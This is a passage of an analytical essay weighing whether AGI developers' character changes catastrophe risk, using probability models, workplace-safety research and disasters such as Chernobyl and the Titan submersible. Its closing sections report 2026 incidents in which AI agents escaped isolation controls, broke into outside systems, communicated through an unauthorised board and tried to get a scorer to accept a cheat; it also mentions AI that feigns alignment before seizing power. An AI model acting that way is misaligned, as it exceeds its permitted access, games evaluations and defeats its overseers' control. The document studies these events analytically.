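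Favouring one person may not require extra instructions either. Snarles, who started the thread, saw very little conceptual difference between an AI that understands one person's values and an AI that understands a combination of everyone's. DanArmak replied that combining them is the hard part, because there are many ways to do it and people will disagree about which to use. If he is right, an AI that serves only its builder could be simpler than a fair one and less likely to contain a fatal bug. Someone would also have to define fairness. A commenter on *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage* observed that a builder who wants an AI to respect a process that considers everybody's wants is still giving it something he himself loves.

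Obedient AI could also lower the risk of discovery. Snarles expected that building AGI would take a team, whose members could keep it for themselves only if they could enforce cooperation. In Forethought's scenarios, an executive replaces the team with obedient AI, so there may be no colleague left to object. The LessWrong argument therefore offers some reassurance about greedy builders but very little about those who want power over people.

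### Which cases the independence claim covers

The table combines two questions, whether anyone has solved alignment before the launch and whether the builders mean well.

| | Builders mean well | Builders mean harm or want to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | The AI pursues goals that nobody chose | The AI pursues goals that nobody chose, and its builders may help it to gain power |
| Alignment solved | The AI serves decent aims, unless worse people copy it, steal it or take over the company | The AI serves its owners at everyone else's expense |

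The independence claim is about the top row. It would also hold in the bottom row if "catastrophe" meant only that an AI escapes human control, because an aligned AI would obey Dr. Evil as reliably as Dr. Good. If permanent tyranny also counts as a catastrophe, the claim fails in the bottom row.

Bad motives can also matter in the top row. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with AI that only appears to be aligned and later takes power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, thought a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This could be decisive if the AI was still too weak to take over by itself, though it makes no difference if the AI could defeat everybody unaided.

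Builders' values matter more when the builders are more likely to have solved alignment before they launch. Suppose an unaligned AGI has a 95% chance of causing catastrophe whoever builds it, while an aligned one has a 5% chance with well-meaning builders and a 60% chance with bad ones. If there is a 5% chance that alignment is solved, the total risk is about 91% with well-meaning builders and 93% with bad ones. If there is an 80% chance, the risks are 23% and 67%. Technical progress lowers the risk from both groups but makes the difference between them much larger.

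These figures assume that both groups are equally likely to solve alignment, which may not be true. A patient tyrant has good reason to keep his AI under control, while a kind builder in a hurry to cure the sick may launch too soon.

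## How to weigh overconfidence against technical difficulty

A kind builder in a hurry can cause a catastrophe by launching a system that others would have held back, or by building it badly. The danger that either fault adds depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe and on what other teams do. People who argue about developers' character rarely put numbers on any of this, so it is hard to tell exactly what they disagree about.

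The risk from a single team is the chance that it launches a system before it is ready, multiplied by the chance that such a launch ends in catastrophe. The more likely a rival is to launch anyway, the less one team's good behaviour can achieve. The figures in the example below are invented to show how these probabilities interact, and are not estimates of the real risk.

### How much carelessness adds

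If carelessness multiplies the odds of failure by ten, and a careful team has a 20% chance of failure, a careless team has a 71% chance. Odds are the ratio of failures to successes, so the careful team's odds of failure are 1 to 4 and the careless team's are 10 to 4, or 10 failures in 14 launches. In general, if a careful team's launch fails with probability p, a careless team's fails with probability 10p / (1 + 9p).

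| Difficulty of the problem | Careful team's launch fails | Careless team's launch fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Middling | 20% | 71% | 51 points |
| Easy | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |

A developer's character matters most when the technical problem is moderately hard. The difference is largest when a careful team would fail 24% of the time and a careless one 76%. When the problem is very easy or very hard, carelessness adds about nine catastrophes per thousand launches. Those nine are most of the catastrophes if the problem is very easy. If it is very hard, a careful team would succeed in only ten launches per thousand, and carelessness turns about nine of those successes into catastrophes.

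Someone who thinks the problem is very hard can therefore agree that vanity ruins engineering and still say that it hardly matters who launches. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a careful team has no good methods to follow, would probably put the factor close to one instead of ten. If good methods exist and a careless team ignores them, the factor could be much larger than ten. At middling difficulty, a factor of two would raise the careless team's chance of failure to only 33%, while a factor of a hundred would raise it to 96%.

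Two people can both put the risk that a careful team's launch fails near 50% and still disagree about how much the builders' character matters. One may believe that safe AGI is either very hard or easy and have no idea which. If they give the two cases equal weight, they should expect a careful launch to fail 49.6% of the time and a careless one 50.4%, because character hardly matters in either case. The other may be sure that the problem is of middling difficulty and that a careful team would fail half the time. They should then expect a careless team to fail 91% of the time.

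### The decision to launch, and the rival

Now suppose the problem is very hard, and that a careful team has a 10% chance of launching while a reckless one has a 90% chance. The careful team creates a risk of about 10% and the reckless team about 90%. Nearly all of that 80-point difference comes from the reckless team's greater willingness to launch, and less than one point comes from its worse engineering.

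A reckless rival changes the picture. If it acts independently, and has the same 90% chance of launching, the total risk is about 91% when the other team is careful and 99% when both are reckless. The careful team now lowers the risk by eight points instead of eighty. (It also raises the chance of survival from 1% to 9%.) The same launch chances give these totals at each level of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Careful team alone | Reckless team alone | Careful team and reckless rival | Two reckless teams |
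|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 10% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Middling | 2% | 64% | 65% | 87% |
| Easy | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

These totals leave out the harm done by waiting. If the problem is easy, a team that launches only 10% of the time is withholding something useful for little reason, and Goertzel would object that people like his grandmother could suffer from the delay. The totals are also calculated as if a successful launch did nothing to stop the rival. If a careful team's AGI could protect people from a reckless team's, the true risk at medium difficulty would be lower.

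The view that the danger lies in the project depends on the 99% figure. If that figure is right, better engineers can do little except decline to launch. The view that arrogance raises the risk can rest on the factor of ten if the problem is moderately hard. If the problem is very hard, that view has to rest on the gap between a 10% and a 90% chance of launching.

People who blame competition point to the rival's 90% chance of launching, and to the possibility that the careful team's chance won't stay at 10%. If a race pushed that chance to 60%, the risk from the careful team alone would rise to 59%, although nobody on the team had become more arrogant. In the very hard case, halving the rival's chance of launching would cut the total risk from 91% to 50%, whereas persuading the careful team never to launch would cut it only to 90%. With many rivals, the unilateralist's curse makes it likely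 that somebody launches even if few of them are reckless.

The case for worrying most about the builders' values depends on launches not failing. If the problem is very hard, 1% of a careful team's launches do not fail, compared with 80% if it is moderately hard.

Calibration also affects which designs a team launches, which the tables don't show. For example, two teams might each produce a sound design half the time. A sound design has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and an unsound one has a 99% chance, whichever team launches it. The well-calibrated team can tell the designs apart and launches only the sound ones, while the other team can't and decides by coin toss. Both teams launch half the time, but 0.1% of the calibrated team's launches end in catastrophe, compared with about 50% of the other team's.

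The calibrated team chose a better design, though neither team's temperament made any design worse. That difference in choice refutes the independence claim if there are sound designs to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there are none among the designs people could build with present methods.

### Rough numbers

Nobody has measured these quantities, and Yudkowsky disliked made-up probabilities. In an SL4 discussion about dispersing AIs throughout the universe, he attacked the argument that someone who repeats a gamble 20 times has a 99% chance of winning. That figure is right only if each attempt has about a 21% chance of success and the attempts are independent. He also objected to people who say they have a 1% chance of success when they should admit that they don't know how to solve the problem. The same objection applies to the careful team's 1% in the very hard case.

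*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned about it. People often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also one of the options. This defence is right but incomplete, because invented numbers can show which assumption drives a conclusion but not whether that assumption is true.

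People also need to say which probability they mean. Caplan complained on Econlib in March 2016 that Yudkowsky had called certain outcomes possible without giving an unconditional probability and a time frame. Caplan doubted much of the argument but found it plausible that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice". In the example above, one person could put the risk at 99% assuming a launch, another could put it at 10% without that assumption, and both could be describing the same careful team.

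### The chance that the argument is wrong

An overconfident builder will get these numbers wrong, and so will an overconfident critic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this when the stakes are very high. They imagined a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader should not simply adopt the figure, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound:

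P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. In the paper's example both are one in a thousand, which adds one in a million to the risk and makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

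Such mistakes are fairly common. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even people who know the stakes make them. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

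The paper's main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An analysis that supported the safety report for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk of one such disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

The analysis did have a gap. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies, despite countless natural collisions, as evidence of safety. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the reader has to estimate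 P(X | not A) separately and can't assume the worst.

Further arguments that do not depend on the same assumptions can reduce the doubt. For the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. But such arguments do not justify every tiny probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The chance that some part of the physics is wrong must be vastly larger than that.

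An AI company's safety case should be adjusted for the chance that its reasoning is flawed. Suppose a company concludes that its new system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is about 1.1%, or eleven times the company's estimate. For a company so overconfident that half its safety cases are flawed, the same calculation gives a risk of about 10%. Both companies would report 0.1%. A developer's character therefore affects how much an outsider should trust a low risk estimate, even when the outsider can find nothing wrong with the calculation.

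Very high estimates need adjusting too, but downwards. Suppose an argument implies a 98% chance of catastrophe, and someone would have estimated 10% without it. If they think the argument has an even chance of being sound, and that the risk is 10% if it isn't, their estimate should be 54%. If they give the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, their estimate should be about 19%. If they reject it completely, their estimate should still be 10%. Doubt about a pessimist's reasoning should move people towards what they would otherwise believe, and to zero only if they already had good reason to think there was no danger.

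It is a mistake to dismiss fears about AGI as "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands action by describing an enormous harm with a minute probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The objection would apply only if we discounted those probabilities enormously for overconfidence.

### One in a billion

During the 2010 dispute about Yudkowsky's self-importance, multifoliaterose commented on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* that Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role in his own Friendly AI project was less than one in a billion. Read literally, the estimate was odd, since Yudkowsky was already the project's main researcher. Multifoliaterose later explained that the figure covered only an attempt by Yudkowsky and at most a dozen collaborators to build a Friendly AI by themselves, not Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy.

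One reader asked him to divide the figure into three parts and say which was so small: the chance that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, the chance that the Institute contributes if someone does, or the chance that Yudkowsky contributes if the Institute does. Another reader roughly estimated a 10% chance that the world could build AGI within a few decades, a 1% chance that a team of supergeniuses could then build the Friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky could assemble such a team. Multiplied, these give one in 10,000.

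Someone defended the lower figure by pointing out that success might require three independent events with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, or nine with a one-in-ten chance. That is easy to imagine. The reply was that one in a billion is justified only if such a chain is virtually certain to be necessary. If there is a modest chance that success requires much less, that possibility supplies nearly all of the total. With a 90% chance that one in a billion is the right figure, and a 10% chance that one in 10,000 is:

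0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>

The result is one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate, even though the calculation gives multifoliaterose a 90% chance of being right. Ord and colleagues had made a similar calculation about their own paper. They allowed a 90% chance that readers should ignore their method and accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the correct figure was one in a million. The result was still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

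Multifoliaterose felt that remarks of this kind could justify nearly anything, and the complaint has some merit. Anyone can invent a model that produces a larger number and insist that we give it 10% credence. Ord and colleagues faced the same objection, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answered that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel out. We therefore need reasons to give an alternative model any particular credence. The supergenius calculation came with a few, though not very strong ones, and multifoliaterose objected that a similar estimate assumed Friendly AI would arrive before unfriendly AI.

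Very small probabilities are sometimes correct, such as the chance of winning a lottery, which is reliable because the rules are known. A commenter called Unknowns suggested a way to feel how extreme such numbers are, using an imaginary machine that always prints a 1 if a certain religion is true and prints a 0 or a 1 at random if it is not. Someone who starts by giving the religion a one-in-a-billion chance should think it about as likely as not after thirty 1s in a row. Unknowns would have converted by then, but another commenter was happy to wait for 66 or more, which corresponds to a starting chance of about one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and said he took his model of the world seriously.

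Scepticism does not make an invented number more reliable. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi thought nuclear energy was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. About two years later he oversaw the construction of the first nuclear pile. The essay suggests that he made up the fifty years while playing the solemn doubter. Multifoliaterose may have made the same mistake.

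### Should Yudkowsky's record count against his estimates?

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a more careful case against deferring to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He wrote it after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post caused a great stir, though Garfinkel thought the post contained no substantial new arguments. He took the reaction as a sign that people were adopting Yudkowsky's beliefs because Yudkowsky held them.

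Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had perhaps thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments, but he pointed to Yudkowsky's history of dramatic predictions. As a young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. In the 2000s he was very confident of a fast takeoff, although the arguments for it had large gaps. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%, and that Yudkowsky's record made him a poor guide to which was right.

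He later conceded that the essay had not done enough to support this conclusion, and that his examples, the first to come to mind, were quite possibly a biased sample. A similar search might turn up embarrassing predictions by almost any prominent thinker. But he still thought the nanotechnology forecast was more than a youthful error, because Yudkowsky had organised his working life around it and it closely resembled his later predictions about AI.

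Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that people with clean track records have usually avoided making big claims. He thought that in a new field, people with original ideas will have mixed records. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but wanted people to correct for this and still take his worldview seriously. Garfinkel answered that originality is different from calibration, because the first person to take an idea seriously may have been unusually perceptive, or may have believed more than the evidence supported and been lucky.

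Both have a point, and much depends on what the reader wants from Yudkowsky. Someone looking for dangers that nobody else has noticed should read the most original thinker available and can ignore his percentages. Someone dividing money between causes needs the percentages. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave the example of preventing human extinction from engineered diseases. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, that work makes a difference in only one world in 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. (Shah had heard the 99.99% second-hand and did not insist that Yudkowsky believed it.)

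Ngo replied that people should not adopt Yudkowsky's figure for one question while ignoring his views on related ones. He preferred to consider each thinker's outlook as a whole, work out what actions follow from it, and look for a compromise between them. The exact percentages then matter less, because someone who thinks a danger is 45% likely will often recommend the same work as someone who thinks it is 90% likely. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, a participant explaining MIRI's strategy said that Yudkowsky's probability was "more concentrated" on certain developments than his own. The participant had still come to favour technical research, for somewhat different reasons. But Shah pointed out that people who compromise must decide how much influence each outlook gets. Cutting Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of all their resources.

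### Counting the same doubt once

Ngo also gave a numerical illustration. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then gave the result 30% of the weight and the others 70%:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice what the others believe and less than a quarter of what Yudkowsky believes. Doubt about one estimator has moved the answer towards the views of other informed people. But if the reader chose a weight as low as 30% *because* Yudkowsky is overconfident, the halving counts his overconfidence a second time. Without the halving, the answer is 34%. Both steps are legitimate if the weight reflects something else, such as how many other researchers have thought about the question.

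The mistake is easier to miss in an argument with several premises. Yudkowsky's case for the independence claim has four, from the scarcity of acceptable goals to the lack of a second try. A sceptic who thinks there is a 30% chance that Yudkowsky is unreliable might give each premise a 70% chance and multiply them to get 24%. Taking off another 30% for his general overconfidence lowers the figure to 17%. This repeats the error with the biased coin, because it counts a single doubt about Yudkowsky's judgement five times. That doubt alone should have reduced the figure to about 70%. To justify a lower number, the sceptic would need separate objections to the individual premises.

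People can overcount agreement in the same way. If five researchers put the risk at 10% because they all respect a sixth who does, the five have not added any independent estimates. Ngo worried that when everyone defers to the people who sound most measured, those people may mostly be deferring to one another.

Discounting Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty for overconfidence may give people who find him arrogant more reason to worry about arrogant builders. If carelessness multiplies the odds of failure by ten, a discount that lowers a careful team's chance of failure from 99% to 40% lowers a careless team's only from 99.9% to 87%. The difference between the teams grows from less than one percentage point to 47. This assumes that the 40% reflects a moderately hard problem rather than uncertainty about whether the problem is easy or nearly impossible. Larger discounts may continue to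 increase the worry, unless they go so far that the problem looks easy. The argument also depends on carelessness really multiplying the odds by about ten, which no judgement of Yudkowsky can settle.

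## Do careful developers have fewer accidents?

No AGI disaster has happened, so there is no data on how much carelessness raises the odds of one. There is far more evidence about accidents in ordinary work. In the United States in 2006, 5,804 people died because of their work and about 4.1 million were injured or became ill. Psychologists have long asked whether accidents depend more on the worker or on the workplace.

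### Accidents at work

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 published studies of people as different as Swedish fishermen, hairdressers, coal miners, infantry soldiers and the staff of a nuclear power plant. Some of the studies measured personal traits. Others measured "safety climate", meaning one worker's view, or a group's shared view, of their employer's safety policies and practices.

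The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation near 0 means the trait or climate does little to help predict accidents. A negative correlation means accidents tend to be fewer where the trait or climate is stronger.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accidents and injuries | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.26 | 852 workers |
| Belief that one controls events | −0.26 | 2,446 workers |
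| Neuroticism | 0.19 | 5,129 workers |
| Taste for risk | 0.20 (possibly chance) | 820 workers |
| Quality of leadership | −0.16 | 1,585 workers |
| One worker's view of the safety climate | −0.14 | 27,639 workers |
| A group's shared safety climate | −0.39 | 421 groups |

These relationships are modest. If conscientiousness and accident records both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.26 would mean that 58% of the less conscientious half of a workforce had a worse record than the typical worker, compared with 42% of the more conscientious half.

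Group climate had the strongest association with accidents of anything in the table, which looks like a victory for the workplace over the person. But much of its lead could come from averaging. Whether a particular worker falls off a ladder this year is largely luck, and luck partly cancels out when researchers add up the accidents of a whole group. If the correlation for individuals is r, and m workers share a climate but have independent luck, the correlation for groups is:

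r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/m)

With r at 0.14 and nine workers in each group, the formula gives 0.39. The two climate figures in the table could therefore both result from a climate that has the same small effect on every worker. Among individuals, conscientiousness predicts accidents somewhat better than a worker's view of the climate does, though the estimate for conscientiousness comes from a much smaller sample.

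The order is reversed for safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards. Christian and colleagues found that it correlated 0.49 with a worker's view of the climate and only 0.18 with conscientiousness. Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, likewise found that views of the climate accounted for most of the explained variation in behaviour, though personality added a substantial amount. Agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, and anger, impulsiveness and sensation-seeking were also meaningfully associated with behaviour. Another meta-analysis, *Contrasting perceptual, attitudinal and dispositional approaches*, found that agreeableness predicted accidents better than workers' perceptions of safety did, although none of the factors it covered was strongly related to accidents.

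Accident counts are a poor measure of who is careful, because accidents are rare and depend partly on chance. Christian and colleagues found that workers who knew more about safety behaved much more safely (a correlation of 0.61), but they found no clear relationship between that knowledge and accidents.

The person and the workplace are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Managers' commitment to safety is part of the climate, and across groups it had a correlation of −0.36 with accidents. A reckless chief executive may have few accidents personally but cause many by cutting the training budget, and studies like these would count those accidents as an effect of the workplace.

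Most of the studies measured safety climate and accidents at the same time, so part of the link could arise because workers who had recently seen colleagues hurt thought worse of their employer. Many accidents also go unrecorded. *Safety Climate and Injuries* cites an audit suggesting that American workers fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. A company that punishes workers for reporting injuries can therefore look safer than one that encourages reporting.

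On balance, the evidence suggests that character does affect accidents, but it comes from familiar dangers such as ladders and machinery. A conscientious worker can avoid a hazard that somebody has already identified, but people who claim that character makes no difference are worried about faults that nobody yet knows how to find.

### Three disasters

Investigations of single disasters show more clearly what people knew beforehand. The most famous investigation revised its conclusions about the role of the people involved.

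Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of its backup power supply. That August, at a meeting in Vienna, the Soviet academician Valeriy Legasov presented the official explanation that the operators had caused the explosion by breaking a very unlikely combination of rules. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied on this explanation for the agency's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Western nuclear experts wanted to reassure people that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, and according to Nuclear Engineering International they endorsed the emphasis on human error.

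*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), by the same advisory group, moved much of the blame to the reactor. In the state the reactor had reached that night, more steam in the cooling water increased the power, which boiled more water. A second fault was in the emergency control rods, which were meant to stop the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. As a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. The group thought this was probably decisive, though it could not be certain what had started the surge in power.

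People at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised design changes but did not make them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but they occurred at Chernobyl in almost every detail.

Some of the operators' supposed violations broke no rule. For example, no rule forbade them to run the reactor for long periods at low power, although there should have been one. They did break a rule about how many control rods had to remain in the core, but they did not know the main reason for the rule. The equipment that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer. The advisory group still criticised the operators severely for changing the plan on the spot, instead of stopping, when they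 could not reach the planned power level for the test.

Physicists may have understood the reactor, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but the people at the controls did not share that understanding.

A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, considered whether the personalities of Chernobyl's operators had contributed to the accident. Psychologists had studied the plant's staff before and after the accident. The commission concluded that the staff were "no better, but no worse" than those at other plants, and did not differ enough for their personalities to have been a direct cause.

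This is good evidence against blaming an unusually reckless crew. It does not show that attitudes were harmless, because the advisory group found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers and regulators as well as operators. If every plant had the same bad habits, a comparison between plants could not reveal what those habits did. (The argument continued after 1992. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed parts of the revised account in Nuclear Engineering International, though he had his own conduct to defend.)

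The Castle Bravo nuclear test, which Ord and colleagues use as an example of a flawed model, is a better case of a fault that nobody had noticed. Its designers knew that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but they wrongly assumed that another, lithium-7, was inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Honesty and patience would not have helped the designers find the missing reaction. Better calibration might still have reduced the harm, since the true yield was almost twice the top of their predicted range. If they had trusted their forecast less, they could have cleared a larger area without knowing what was wrong with the calculation.

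The loss of the Titan submersible gives people who think temperament matters a much stronger case. The vessel imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, who had designed the vessel, was piloting it, and ran OceanGate, the company that operated it. The U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report, announced in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), is more than 300 pages long and contains 17 safety recommendations.

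Investigators concluded that the main cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering procedures for safety, testing and maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* (2025). The hull was made of carbon fibre, which was cheaper than the usual metal, and the vessel had no proper certification. Rush ignored repeated warnings that it was dangerous, as Deliso (2025) reported in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. The investigators thought he had been negligent and would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived (Michigan Public, 2025). This is their opinion, not a court's verdict, and Rush could not respond to it.

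Rush travelled in the submersible himself, which suggests that he sincerely believed in it and that his values were not the obvious problem. If the investigators are right, his faults were overconfidence and an inability to take criticism, which the report connects with particular decisions about testing and certification. Oversight could also have been different. The BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report* quotes the chair of the investigation, Jason Neubauer, calling for stronger oversight of operators who try out new ideas beyond the reach of existing rules. An inspector with the power to stop the dive could have prevented the deaths even if Rush remained overconfident.

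Disasters alone also can't show whether leaders' character affects the risk of accidents, because investigators rarely study companies that haven't had one. Suppose eight out of ten companies that have a fatal accident turn out to have leaders who brushed off warnings. If the same were true of eight out of ten companies without accidents, the comparison would give no evidence that brushing off warnings makes accidents more likely.

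These disasters differ in who knew about the danger. Nobody at Castle Bravo knew that lithium-7 would react. Chernobyl's designers knew about the flaw in the control rods but did not fix it, and the operators did not understand the danger they were creating. Rush had heard the warnings himself. More care can prevent an accident when somebody has noticed the fault and somebody with authority is willing to act. The independence claim is in effect a prediction that the fatal fault in an AGI will be one that nobody has noticed, as at Castle Bravo.

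### AI agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack while working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but the attack was not part of the task.

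Outsiders could check some of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and described what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be kept separate had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

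Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI was not monitoring its experiment closely enough, since it learned what had happened from the victim.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures, dating back to April, on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

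Anthropic has made safety part of its identity, yet its agents also attacked organisations unconnected to the tests. People who hold the independence claim can reasonably cite this as support. The two companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and on this view those methods produce agents that go beyond what anybody intended, regardless of the developers' character.

The incidents fit the other views about as well. If competition hurries everyone, both companies will make mistakes in their tests. More care can prevent an incorrectly configured test, so someone who blames carelessness could say that neither company was careful enough. Also, the independence claim is about catastrophes, and none of the incidents was one.

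### Why counting incidents settles little

The number of incidents means little without the number of tests. Three break-ins in 30,000 tests would be a much better record than one in 1,000. Testing is also a precaution. A company that never tests whether its models can hack will have no accidents in such tests, but it may discover that they can only after it has sold them.

Even when companies do equal amounts of testing, small incident counts are misleading. If two equally careful companies have four incidents between them, there is a 62.5% chance that one company will have at least three. If one company were instead twice as safe as the other, a standard statistical test would need about 70 incidents between them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

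Unequal disclosure can reverse the ranking. Suppose a careful company has ten incidents and finds and reports nine of them, while a careless company has twenty but finds and reports only six. The careless company will look better, just as a factory can improve its injury record by making workers afraid to report injuries.

Incidents at different companies may also share a cause. If two companies hire the same contractor to build their tests, one mistake by the contractor can cause a failure at each, and treating those failures as independent counts the contractor's carelessness twice. The same problem arises when companies use similar training methods, because several can repeat an error that one of them made first.

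Finding the cause of one incident would be more useful than comparing totals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what they did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. These checks could help distinguish a problem with methods that everyone uses from a fault that somebody at the company had noticed and left alone. Only the second would reflect badly on that company's character in particular.

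The July investigators had six days. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had not redacted anything important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the redactions, but a short visit is still not a full investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things. Chernobyl is a reason to treat any early explanation as provisional, especially when it comes mainly from the organisation responsible. Blame for that accident shifted substantially once investigators had information that the first account had left out.

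### What the companies did next

A company's response to an incident may reveal more about the company than the incident does, because its leaders can no longer say they did not know. The AI companies did more in response than the Soviet designers, who learned of a problem with their control rods in 1983, sent out a warning and left the rods as they were.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The paused training, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

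These pauses are hard to rank because they covered different work, and their length and cost don't show whether they fixed the problem. OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

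A critic could take the September incident as proof that OpenAI had resumed too soon, while a defender could answer that the company caught the agent and responded with a broader pause. To choose between these plausible readings, we would need to know whether the new failure had the same cause as the old one and what OpenAI's staff believed when they restarted.

Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than a pause after a public attack, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned release. That is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008 when he asked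 developers to admit that they were not ready.

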